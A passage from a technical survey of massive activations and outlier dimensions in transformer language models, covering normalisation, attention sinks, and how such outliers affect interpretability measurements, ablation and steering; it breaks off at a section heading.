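where M is the set of massive dimensions and r is the average over ordinary tokens only. The first sum is the part of the resting level that the massive dimensions carry. Calculating it takes only the stored weights and one pass over some text, but it doesn't show how the values got there.

Two edits would test whether massive activations set the resting level. The first keeps the first token's key in every head after layer 7 but sets its value vector to zero, so heads can still attend to the token but receive nothing from it. If typical gates moved from −1.0 to −0.9, the spike token would supply about a tenth of the threshold through attention. The second edit leaves the first token alone and sets the massive dimensions to zero at all ordinary tokens, rescaling the rest of each vector to keep its length before normalisation. Because the rescaling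 also makes the remaining coordinates slightly larger, this edit would need a control that removes equally large values from other dimensions. The evidence from Phi-2 and the Qwen3-style model suggests that the second edit would open many more gates than the first.

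## Do outliers rescale the other activations instead of offsetting them?

A large coordinate can affect the next layer in two ways. It can add a constant offset through the weights that multiply it, and it increases the divisor in RMSNorm, which shrinks every other coordinate of the same token. Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers exist mainly to cause this shrinking, which they call outlier-driven rescaling.

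Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, all equal to 1. RMSNorm with learned scales of 1 leaves it unchanged. If one coordinate is 64 instead, the divisor becomes

√((4,095 + 64²) / 4,096) ≈ 1.41

and every other coordinate falls to 0.71. With an outlier of 192, the divisor is 3.16 and the others fall to 0.32. The outlier itself comes out at 45 and 61, respectively. Tripling it therefore cuts the other coordinates by more than half but increases its own normalised value by only a third.

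### Tiny scales on the largest dimensions

If an outlier is useful only for shrinking the other activations, the model has to suppress it afterwards, which the learned scales g in RMSNorm can do. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that dimension 304 was large for nearly every token. Most of the model's scales were close to 1, but the scale for dimension 304 fell as low as 0.004. The paper gives 0.006 as a typical value for such dimensions, which would reduce the 45 in the example to 0.27, less than an ordinary coordinate.

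The team also derived a bound on the size of the normalised vector:

rms(RMSNorm(h)) ≤ max|g| · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

r is the outlier's share of the vector's length, and ε is the outlier's scale relative to the largest scale. In the example, r² is 0.5 for the outlier of 64 and 0.9 for the outlier of 192, so with ε = 0.006 the bound is 0.71 and 0.32, respectively. With ε = 1 the bound is 1 in both cases, because RMSNorm gives every vector the same length before applying the scales. An outlier can therefore shrink a block's whole input only if the model also suppresses the outlier.

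The small scales suggest that dimension 304 contributes little, but a block only uses g multiplied by its own weights. Large weights on that dimension could make up for a scale of 0.004, so one would have to measure the product to know how much the dimension contributes.

Outliers also form in models without trainable scales. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compared several kinds of normalisation in models with 130 million parameters. It measured outliers by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. In every model that normalises the input of each block, kurtosis peaked at more than 10,000 times its starting value, and it was highest in the model without trainable scales.

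### Clipping, gating and scaling during training

Qiu and colleagues tested their idea by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Some models used ordinary attention, and others used gated attention, which already removes much of the need for massive activations.

| Attention | Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | none | 6,000 | 1.964 |
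| ordinary | activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| ordinary | activations clipped at 100 | – | training diverged |
| ordinary | DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| gated | none | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| gated | activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| gated | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| gated | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping at 100 ruins training with ordinary attention, but with gated attention, clipping at 10 makes the result only 0.003 worse. The instability must therefore come mostly from massive activations and the attention sinks they support. Outlier dimensions seem to matter much less.

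Clipping limits both offsets and gains, so it can't be used to distinguish them. It may not even show that the model uses the large values to compute anything. In these models, which have 2,048 dimensions, a single activation of 6,000 raises the normalisation divisor to about 133. If the other coordinates are around 1, an activation of 100 raises it to only 2.4. Normalisation divides gradients by the same number, so clipping could make the gradients that pass through it at the first token more than 50 times as large, which alone might make training diverge.

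PreAffine multiplies the vector by a learned scale for each dimension before normalisation:

PreAffine(h) = RMSNorm(p ⊙ h)

A modest value in the residual stream can then become an outlier inside the normalisation step. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, one entry of p reached 7.19, while the scale after normalisation for the same dimension was 0.06. Outliers in the residual stream grew sharply during the first tenth of training and then shrank, probably because p took time to grow. PreAffine moves the outlier into a parameter but preserves both the shrinking of the other activations and any offset, so its success is consistent with either explanation.

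GatedNorm is a better test. It multiplies the normalised vector x by a gate computed from x itself:

GatedNorm(x) = sigmoid(W₂ · SiLU(W₁ x)) ⊙ x

Each gate's two matrices are connected through only 16 intermediate values, so all the gates add 3.7 million parameters to the 2-billion-parameter model, or about 0.2%. The gates let the model control the size of each coordinate directly, and the outliers shrink, as the rescaling hypothesis predicts. The scales in g also no longer suppress any dimension strongly, and the most extreme one is 0.73.

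This gate can also create a constant, because each factor can depend on the sign of the coordinate it multiplies. If x has a standard normal distribution, for example, x · sigmoid(x) averages about 0.21. Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate with only one number per token, which is much less able to create a constant. It reduced the outlier dimensions about as much as the full gate, which is their best evidence for rescaling. But it hardly improved the model's performance, so the full gate probably performs better because it does more than outliers could.

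The advantage is clearer in larger models. With gated attention in every version, the 24.6-billion-parameter model averaged 52.7% on eleven benchmarks without further changes, 53.0% with PreAffine and 54.8% with GatedNorm. After quantisation to 4 bits, the averages were 50.9%, 49.8% and 53.4%. PreAffine doesn't help after quantisation, which makes sense if it only relocates the outliers.

### Spikes as a by-product of architecture

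Shangwen Sun and colleagues instead regard massive activations as an artefact of pre-norm, the usual design, in which a block normalises its input but not its output. This puts no limit on how much a block can add to the residual stream. In their view, the model uses the resulting large values, but they aren't strictly necessary. The team tested this by changing the normalisation in their 7-billion-parameter model.

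| Normalisation | Perplexity | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| block input (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| block input and output (sandwich) | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| block output, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three alternatives reduce the spike without worsening perplexity. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the conference version of the study, describes spikes as "hidden global settings" and attributes their overlap with attention sinks to normalisation.

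Normalising a block's output limits what it can add to any one coordinate. With 4,096 dimensions and learned scales of 1, the limit is 64, so reaching 520 takes at least nine blocks or larger scales. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that activations grow at a controlled rate under this arrangement, whereas pre-norm sets no bound. But the bound depends on the learned scales, so the sandwich arrangement does not guarantee small values. Owen and colleagues cite an investigation that traced Gemma 3's enormous activations to its output normalisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model that uses sandwich normalisation throughout and, as a further safeguard, divides the sum of the first n block outputs by √n.

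Other experiments suggest that large outliers are dispensable. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* reports that normalising queries and keys suppressed outliers in a 160-million-parameter model without changing its perplexity. The survey by Su and colleagues describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that trained on a trillion tokens without extreme outliers. That model combined three changes, including switching to the Muon optimiser and using an RMSNorm with a single learned scale.

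Most of these results don't refute rescaling, because its strength depends on how large an outlier is relative to the rest of the vector. Among coordinates of size 1, an outlier of 64 reduces the others by 29%, so a model whose largest activation is 92 could still use rescaling. Shangwen Sun and colleagues also measured only the largest activation, not whether some dimensions stayed large for most tokens. DynamicTanh is a stronger test because it removes the shared divisor.

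### Why the results for DynamicTanh differ

DynamicTanh treats each coordinate separately:

DynamicTanh(h) = γ ⊙ tanh(αh) + β

Here α is one learned number per layer, while γ and β have an entry for each dimension. The tanh function squashes large values towards 1 or −1, but it acts on each coordinate separately, so no coordinate can shrink another.

In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, DynamicTanh raised the loss by 0.252 and perplexity by about 29%. (The paper reports 0.259, the difference from the model with gated attention.) In the 7B study, perplexity fell by 1%.

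Learning rate is probably the main reason for the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a peak learning rate of 0.0043. With DynamicTanh, training diverged at 0.001 and succeeded only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. The 7B study used 0.0003 for both models, so its baseline did not benefit from a much higher rate.

A low learning rate can raise a model's loss when the number of training tokens is fixed. In the 7B study, cutting the baseline's learning rate to a quarter raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8, a difference in loss of about 0.16. Qiu and colleagues trained their DynamicTanh model at less than an eighth of its baseline's rate. Much of the gap of 0.252 could therefore come from slower learning, although learning rates in different set-ups aren't directly comparable. Training the RMSNorm model at a learning rate of 0.0005 would show how much of the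 gap does.

DynamicTanh's performance also depends on tuning. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), which introduced the method, found that language models need careful starting values for α. At a width of 4,096, the best values were 0.8 before attention and 0.2 elsewhere, and higher values required lower learning rates. The method also needs a learned multiplier after the token embeddings, which should start at the square root of the width, according to the paper's supplement. With these adjustments, LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters reached losses within 0.01 of those with RMSNorm. Qiu and colleagues describe a search over learning rates but no tuning of α. Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun worked on both the DynamicTanh paper and the 7B study, so the 7B team probably knew which settings to use.

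Owen and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. In their one-billion-parameter model, DynamicTanh lowered average accuracy only from 50.3% to 49.9%, but other starting values for the weights gave drastically worse results. Adding weight rescaling brought accuracy back to 50.3%. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that a lower learning rate and larger batches allowed models using a close relative of DynamicTanh to train stably with larger α and more layers.

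Model size alone explains less, since the harm is also small in some models below 2 billion parameters. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found effects on validation loss from −27% to +28%, depending on the amount of data and model size. These models trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far less than in the other studies. Two of six Llama-style runs with DynamicTanh failed to learn, which Verma traced to SwiGLU. Both large studies also use SwiGLU, so a DynamicTanh model can evidently be fragile even when a well-tuned version works.

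Even after tuning, DynamicTanh may perform slightly worse than normalisation. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a validation loss of 2.97 for a small GPT-2 with DynamicTanh and 2.94 with LayerNorm. In all ten models the paper compared, including models for images, speech and DNA, DynamicTanh fitted the training data slightly worse than normalisation did. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, call such methods "fragile at depth" and bring back a scale computed from the data.

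Rescaling by outliers therefore seems useful for fast, stable training but not essential to a good language model. Qiu and colleagues' own experiments with gates fit this. With gated attention, the DynamicTanh model trained at a learning rate of 0.002 and reached a loss of 2.041. Adding a gate after each DynamicTanh layer lowered the loss to 1.969, only 0.018 above the corresponding RMSNorm model. The gates restore control over size, but they also permit a learning rate four times as high, so either could explain the improvement.

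DynamicTanh still has a gain and an offset. In a vision model, α stayed close to the inverse of the activations' standard deviation throughout training, so it acts as a gain that is the same for all tokens. The shift β is an explicit bias, which standard RMSNorm lacks. If outlier dimensions disappear with DynamicTanh, one reason could be that β now supplies an offset they used to provide.

### A few tokens or every token

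RMSNorm works on one token at a time, so a massive activation at the first token cannot shrink the vectors of later tokens. It shrinks only the first token's other coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, this rescaling makes the vector of the token with the massive activation nearly constant.

The spike can affect later tokens through attention, where the sink adds an offset and reduces what the other tokens contribute. Qiu and colleagues compare this to RMSNorm, because a large score raises the softmax's denominator much as a large activation raises RMSNorm's. The sink's small value vector limits its own contribution.

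A training experiment by McClendon and colleagues suggests that the size of the spike token's vector matters more than any one coordinate. They enlarged either the massive activation alone or the 16 largest coordinates together, increasing the vector's size equally in both cases. Further training removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second, although the two changes distorted the vector's direction very differently. An offset depends on direction, so this result favours a role for size. However, the experiment used a 51-million-parameter model in which several coordinates were about as large as the massive activation.

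An outlier dimension, by contrast, can rescale nearly every token. Even if its value a never changes, the resulting gain does. If the other coordinates have a typical size s, normalisation changes that size to about

s / √(s² + a²/d)

Without an outlier, RMSNorm gives every token's activations an RMS of 1. With an outlier of a = 64 and a width of d = 4,096, tokens whose other activations have an RMS of s = 0.5, 1 and 2 before normalisation have 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89 after it. The outlier therefore preserves some information about the strength of each token's content, which normalisation would otherwise erase. A much larger constant outlier makes the divisor almost the same for every token, so RMSNorm starts to act like the fixed gain α in DynamicTanh.

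### Telling an offset from a gain

Mean ablation can't separate the two hypotheses, because it preserves both an offset and a gain. Other tests could.

| Test on an outlier dimension | If it supplies an offset | If it controls the gain |
|---|---|---|
| add stored biases before training | outlier shrinks | outlier remains |
| add a gate with one number per token | outlier remains | outlier shrinks |
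| zero it after normalisation | harmful | nearly harmless |
| leave it out of the divisor only | nearly harmless | harmful |

GPT-OSS has biases in its attention and MLP layers and still has outlier dimensions, which favours the view that outliers rescale the other activations. This is weak evidence, because a gate's stored bias may stay near zero even when the gate needs a threshold. The result with one gate per token favours rescaling more clearly. The last two tests would be the most direct, and they need no new training.

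### Can a gain set a gate's threshold?

For an MLP gate with no stored bias and no normalisation shift, the pre-activation is

z = (w_o·h_o + w_k a) / rms(h)

where h_o contains the ordinary coordinates, a is the outlier in dimension k, and the weights include the learned scales. The divisor is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of z. Whether the gate is above or below zero depends only on the numerator, in which the outlier appears as the offset w_k a.

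A constant gain still moves the operating point closer to zero or further away. If the divisor doubles, an operating point of −1.2 becomes −0.6. A ReLU gate would stay off for the same inputs, while GELU and SiLU gates would switch more gradually.

If a constant is added after the division, such as b or the LayerNorm shift β, the gain can change when a gate switches on. Suppose this constant is −1.2. With a gain of 1, the token's content must contribute more than 1.2 to make z positive. With gains of 0.71 and 0.32, as in the opening example, its contribution before rescaling must exceed 1.7 and 3.8. Here a constant gain below 1 has the same effect as a higher threshold, but only because the model already stores an offset.

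## What do they change for reading a model's internals?

People who study a model's internals compare its vectors, count the directions the vectors spread over, and look at where attention goes. A few large, nearly constant values can dominate all of these measurements and hide other information. Often that information is still in the model, and a different calculation can recover it.

### Cosine similarity

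Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A single large dimension can therefore account for most of the similarity between two tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel calculated how much each dimension contributes to the average similarity of random pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 99.6% of that average. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions contributed 97%. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the top dimension contributed only 3%.

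A large dimension does more harm when it varies than when it is constant, because a constant one makes all vectors look alike but mostly leaves their order intact. Suppose the first of three coordinates is an outlier and the other two hold the content. The table compares the vector (10, 1, 0) with three others.

| Compared with (10, 1, 0) | Content only | All coordinates | Average subtracted | Standardised |
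|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.93 | −0.87 | 0.06 |
| (10, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.78 | −0.42 |
| (10, −1, 0) | −1 | 0.98 | 0.61 | −0.33 |

The first vector has the same content as (10, 1, 0), yet it is the least similar to it. Subtracting the average of the four vectors doesn't help, because the first coordinate still varies the most. Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, makes the first vector the most similar again.

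Timkey and van Schijndel found the same pattern in real models. Subtracting the average brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions vary widely. Standardising worked best and made the late layers match human judgements about as well as the middle layers. The late layers' apparent loss of word meaning was therefore largely due to how similarity was measured.

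Massive activations can also distort standardisation. If one token in 4,096 has a value of 2,557 in some dimension, that token alone gives the dimension a standard deviation of about 40. Dividing by 40 shrinks the other tokens' values, which are usually below 1, to nearly zero. An analyst should therefore leave out tokens with massive activations when calculating the standard deviations.

Outliers also affect comparisons between linear probes. A linear probe is a direction w trained so that w·x separates two kinds of input, such as true and false statements. Suppose two probes have weights (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and the first coordinate of the data never changes while the other two vary independently. The probes' cosine similarity is 0.9, but their outputs are unrelated.

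The covariance-weighted cosine that Tuomi applied to the reference direction avoids this problem because it equals the correlation between the two outputs. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested how well this measure predicts whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another. On truthfulness datasets in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the measure accounted for 98% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 44% for the ordinary cosine. On general language benchmarks, the figures were 94% and 6%.

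These results are about probes, so they don't show that the weighted version is better for comparing activations. The weighted version also did worse with some kinds of probe. When the reference probe was the difference between the two classes' averages, the figure fell from 98% to 79%.

### Dimensionality

The vectors of a text form a matrix with one row per token. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how strong the matrix is along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A common measure of their spread is the entropy

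H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, with pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σₘ σₘ²

which is low when a few directions dominate. In many models H drops sharply in the middle layers, a pattern that researchers call a compression valley.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves that one very long row is enough to cause this. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, then

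p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first.

With the typical values for LLaMA2-7B, M is about 8.8 million, while an ordinary token with a root-mean-square size of 0.4 has a squared length of about 655. In a text of 512 tokens with one spike token, a single direction therefore accounts for at least 96% of the total, and H is at most 0.56 bits, even if the other 511 vectors are all perpendicular to each other. If all 512 directions were equally strong, H would be 9 bits. The minimum share falls to 77% in a text of 4,096 tokens, so the result also depends on the length of the text.

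In LLaMA3-8B, the paper's entropy measure fell to 0.02 in the middle layers, but it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 when the team removed the first MLP's contribution to the first token. Gemma 7B develops the same imbalance in vector length differently. All its vectors start out long, and those of the later tokens shrink.

The paper interprets the valley as a real phase of processing in which the model keeps a few dominant directions and discards redundant information. Low entropy is poor evidence for this, because growth in the first row alone can produce it while every other row stays the same. Linear probes suggest that much information survives. On 32 tasks that use a model's vectors to classify or retrieve text, performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where entropy is lowest. Early and late layers did 10% to 20% worse.

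The middle layers do lose some exchange of information between tokens. The paper's measure of how widely heads spread their attention fell from at least 0.7 in the early layers to between 0.3 and 0.4 in the middle layers. This is a change in what the model computes, whereas much of the fall in H may come from including one row. The simplest way to check is to recalculate H without the spike tokens' rows, leaving the model unchanged.

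Massive activations can affect which layer a researcher chooses to read. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) took its vectors from layer 10 of Evo, a model trained on DNA, partly for numerical stability and partly because measures of spread indicated that compression began at layer 11. A single massive activation can distort such measures. In the language models, by contrast, the best layers were inside the compression valley.

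### Sparse autoencoders

A constant offset in the input can keep features of a sparse autoencoder permanently off or permanently on, so that they carry no information about the text. Simon and colleagues give an example in which one dimension is about 1,000 for every token and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on the large dimension starts with an offset of −10 and never switches on. With a weight of +0.01, it is on for every input.

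The autoencoder's bias is slow to cancel the offset because the active features learn to reproduce the average first, which leaves little error to train the bias. The features learn faster because a tiny change to a weight on the large dimension has a much bigger effect than the same change to the bias.

Centring sets the autoencoder's bias to the average activation from the start of training. The autoencoder subtracts this bias before encoding and adds it back afterwards. On the protein model ESM3, a centred autoencoder with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 biological concepts. An uncentred autoencoder of the same size captured 61, and an uncentred one with four times as many features captured 73.

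Simon and colleagues found that centring changed little in GPT-2, ModernBERT and Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. They did not test the larger SwiGLU models in which the reference direction lies mostly in the massive dimensions, so the offset is worth measuring in those models.

In Phi-2 the offset should be harmless. The model's average vector is short compared with a typical token's vector, with a ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ of roughly 0.35 to 0.5. For ratios in that range, the formula from Simon and colleagues predicts almost no features that are dead from the start. The same average can still hold Phi-2's own gates below zero because training aligned their weights against it.

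Spike tokens can also inflate an autoencoder's reconstruction score. With the LLaMA2-7B values, the first token accounts for about 93% of the total squared length of the activation vectors in a text of 1,024 tokens. An autoencoder trained on every token could therefore remove most of its squared error by learning one constant vector.

Centring activations by subtracting their average can create an offset. A value of 2,557 at one token in 1,024 raises that dimension's average by about 2.5, so subtracting the average shifts every ordinary token by about −2.5 in a dimension where its own value is probably below 1. By default, Simon and colleagues centre on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. A few extreme vectors move it much less than they move the average.

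Practitioners commonly leave out the first token when training sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, excluded activations from padding tokens and from tokens marking the beginning or end of the text. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) likewise prepends the beginning-of-sequence token to each text but excludes its activations. Anyone who uses such an autoencoder should ignore the features that activate at that token, since the autoencoder was not trained on the token's activations.

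Excluding tokens by the length of their vectors is safer than excluding them by position, because dropping the first position isn't always enough. LLaMA2-7B also has a spike on the first period or line break, and *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes further sinks in some models that differ from the one at the beginning.

### Output readouts

To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final normalised vector x by an unembedding matrix. The score, or logit, of token t is u_t·x, where u_t is that token's row of the matrix. If x always contains the same component c, then c adds the same amount, u_t·c, to the logit of t in every context. It therefore acts as an output bias that favours some tokens over others.

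Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found such a component in the last layer of five of eight models. They looked for dimensions with extreme values on at least half of 50,000 text fragments, then set those dimensions to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, set to zero | Distinct tokens predicted |
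|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

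Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions favour common tokens such as "the" and "in", so zeroing these dimensions makes the models predict a wider variety of tokens.

In Pythia-12B, the 36 dimensions add about 5 to the logit of "the", which multiplies its odds against a token without the boost by about 150. The boost is about as large in contexts where the model predicts "States", but there the other 5,084 dimensions outweigh it. The boost therefore works much like a stored output bias. The values in these dimensions are not massive activations, however. Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layer of any of the eight models.

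Part of the boost in Pythia comes from an explicit bias, since the shift β in the final LayerNorm is unusually large in many of the same dimensions. Llama 3 8B has no such shift, and its boost seems to come from the last MLP.

This matters for the logit lens, a method that applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's vector to see which tokens it favours. In Pythia, each token's logit includes the same u_t·β term at every layer. If "the" ranks near the top at a middle layer, the reason may be β more than anything specific to that layer. Subtracting each token's average logit at that layer over many texts removes this constant term and leaves what is specific to the text.

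### Attention maps

Attention maps make sinks look more important than they are, because a sink's value vector is usually so short that it adds little to the head's output. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector shows how much each token contributes more accurately than the weights alone.

Even then, the contribution may have nothing to do with the token's meaning. Qwen3-4B puts no special token in front of the text, so the first token is an ordinary word, yet Shi and colleagues found nearly the same vector there for every text once the spike had appeared. An attention map of a text that begins with "Paris" could therefore show heavy attention to "Paris", but it would probably look much the same if the text began with "Yesterday".

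The attention weight on the sink still shows how idle a head is. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* compared the prompts with the strongest and weakest sinks in Pythia-410M and found that they differed mainly in the middle and last layers. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one loses this information, so a head that gives ordinary tokens 1% of its attention looks as active as one that gives them 90%.

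A missing sink can also mislead. In GPT-OSS, some layers let each token attend only to its recent neighbours, so later tokens in a long text can't attend to the first one in those layers. The paper suggests that this is why sinks seem to come and go from one layer to the next.

### When to subtract the mean

Subtracting the average activation helps show how inputs differ, because it removes what they all share. Doing this only in the analysis doesn't change the model's computation. The subtraction is unnecessary when taking the difference between two activations, because the average cancels.

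Centring activations does harm when the question is why a unit is off, because the average supplies most of a typical gate's threshold. Suppose a gate without a bias gets −1.2 from the average and +0.9 from a token's content. Its pre-activation is −0.3, and GELU outputs about −0.11. After centring, only the 0.9 remains, and the output would be 0.73. The analyst would conclude that the gate responds to this token when it is off. Tuomi points out that an account based on centred activations must add the subtracted term back to explain why the gate is off.

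The solution is to keep the average μ and report two numbers for each gate: its resting level, w·μ + b, and the token's contribution, w·(x − μ).

The average subtracted from activations should come from the same kind of text as the activations under study. Phi-2's averages for prose and code differ, so subtracting the prose average from code activations leaves a constant offset that could be mistaken for content. Digits, word beginnings and word continuations also have their own averages, but these differences matter less because the classes account for only 2% to 4% of the variance around the overall average.

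### Checks for an analyst

1. Give the model its special first token if it expects one. Owen and colleagues found that Gemma 3's massive activations are much smaller without it, so measurements with and without the token aren't comparable.
2. Plot the length of each token's vector at the layer under study. With the LLaMA2-7B values, a spike token's vector is more than 100 times as long as an ordinary one, so even a generous cutoff of ten times the median will find it.
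3. Calculate the result with and without these tokens. If it changes a lot, it mostly describes the spike.
4. Find the five dimensions that contribute most to the average cosine similarity, and recalculate without them. If different pairs now come out as similar, standardise the activations.
5. Compare any similarity score with the scores of random pairs. When Tuomi weighted the cosine by the covariance of the raw residual stream, 5% of random pairs scored above a level of 0.52 to 0.73, so a score of 0.5 would have meant little. With the covariance of the normalised vectors, that level was 0.11.
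6. Before training a sparse autoencoder, normalise each token's vector and then measure γ and the effective number of dimensions. Normalising first stops a spike token from counting more than any other. If γ is high, centre the data. If the effective number of dimensions is below about 2% of the width, Simon and colleagues recommend whitening, which equalises the variance in all directions. In Evo, where four directions hold 99% of the variance, 73% of features were dead at the start even after centring.
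7. Use plenty of data for whitening. Tuomi's whitened comparison, with 8,868 tokens for 2,560 dimensions, failed its own control test. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* used 500 million tokens for 2,304 dimensions.
8. Save the average along with the centred data, and calculate w·μ + b for any unit that seems to ignore an input it should respond to.

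## What do they change for editing a model's internals?

Editing a component's output changes what later layers receive, whereas subtracting an average during analysis doesn't change the model. Any component's output y is the sum of its average ȳ and a part y − ȳ that varies with the text. Later layers may depend on the average as a constant, for instance as a gate's threshold or a key to attend to. An edit meant for the varying part can fail because it also changes ȳ, which affects every text.

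### What to put in an ablated component's place

Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers can replace a component's output with its value on another text chosen at random (resampling).

Suppose a ReLU gate with no bias adds 2 from the token's content to the output of one other component, either A or B. Component A always outputs −2. Component B outputs −1.5 for questions and −2.5 for statements, which are equally common. The gate then outputs 0 with A, while with B it outputs 0.5 for questions and 0 for statements. The table gives the average error in the gate's output after each ablation.

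| Component | Set to zero | Set to mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B: −1.5 or −2.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Zeroing A does slightly more damage than zeroing B, even though A carries no information. Damage from zero ablation therefore doesn't prove that a component carries information, because the gate may depend only on the component's average. Mean ablation and resampling preserve the constant, so they correctly identify B as the informative one.

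When mean ablation replaces a token's entire vector, the replacement is too short, because an average of many vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves. In Phi-2, the average residual vector is 33% to 44% as long as a typical token's. LayerNorm would stretch this average to the usual length, making the reference two to three times as strong as normal. Resampling avoids this because it uses a real vector, but it also brings in information from the wrong text. At the first token, resampling often changes nothing, because a special starting token has the same vector in every text.

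The size of an edit is a poor predictor of how much harm it will do. Tuomi added random noise with the same vector length as the reference component to Phi-2's residual stream. Averaged over all positions, the noise changed predictions by a KL divergence of 0.013 at layers 6 and 10, while removing the reference component changed them by 1.68 and 0.69. Removing it from only eight tokens at layer 6 also changed predictions 32 tokens later, by 0.098. However, the correct tokens did not become consistently less likely, so a changed prediction is not always worse.

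It helps to edit a spike token's key and value separately. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026), which studies a robot-control model, describes three such edits to a starting token with a massive activation. The first sets the token's value to zero, the second replaces it with the value from a different observation, and the third hides the token's key. The first two leave the attention weights unchanged, so they test whether the model needs the offset that the value provides. Only the third prevents other tokens from attending to the starting token. Zeroing the massive activation in the residual stream removes both the offset and the place to put attention.

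### Steering adds a bias

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector v to the residual stream at one layer, usually at every token:

h′ = h + λv

where λ sets the strength. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) describes this as "adding a learned bias to the residual stream". It is an explicit bias of the same kind as the one in a block's output layer.

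A positive component of v along the reference direction pushes nearly all MLP gates toward closed, and a negative one pushes them toward open, because nearly all the gates have a negative weight on that direction. The rest of v raises some gates and lowers others.

In layers 6 to 14 of Phi-2, the average residual vector has a length of 15 to 21. A steering vector of length 20 with a cosine of −0.4 to that average would subtract 8 along the average's direction, or roughly half its length. In Tuomi's tests at layer 10, halving the average roughly tripled the share of strong gate outputs. Even a 20% reduction made predictions more uncertain in Phi-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, while an equal change along a random direction had almost no effect. A steered model could therefore behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the concept that the steering vector represents. How often this happens with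 the steering vectors people use is unknown.

Using the difference between two activations as the steering vector reduces the problem. If the activation for "love" is a love feature plus the average, and the activation for "hate" is a hate feature plus the same average, subtraction cancels the average. Contrastive activation addition, a common method, does this by taking the mean difference in activations between examples with and without a behaviour.

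The cancellation can fail if the two sets of examples are different kinds of text. If the averages for prose and code have the same length and a cosine of 0.8, subtracting the prose average from the code average gives a vector that removes 20% of the reference when added to activations on prose. The spike may also fail to cancel if the researcher averages over all tokens of each prompt and the prompts differ in length. In LLaMA2-7B, a first-token value of 2,557 contributes 256 to the average of a 10-token prompt and 213 to that of a 12-token prompt. The difference of 43 stays in the steering vector, in a dimension where ordinary values are usually below 1. Taking activations only from the last token avoids this, unless that token is a spike token.

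Pairing doesn't guarantee that steering works. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which a small change to the steering vector affects behaviour most. Steering along these directions reversed the intended effect in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition. The reference is also a very sensitive direction, at least in Phi-2, so its overlap with these directions would be worth measuring.

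### Steering at a spike token

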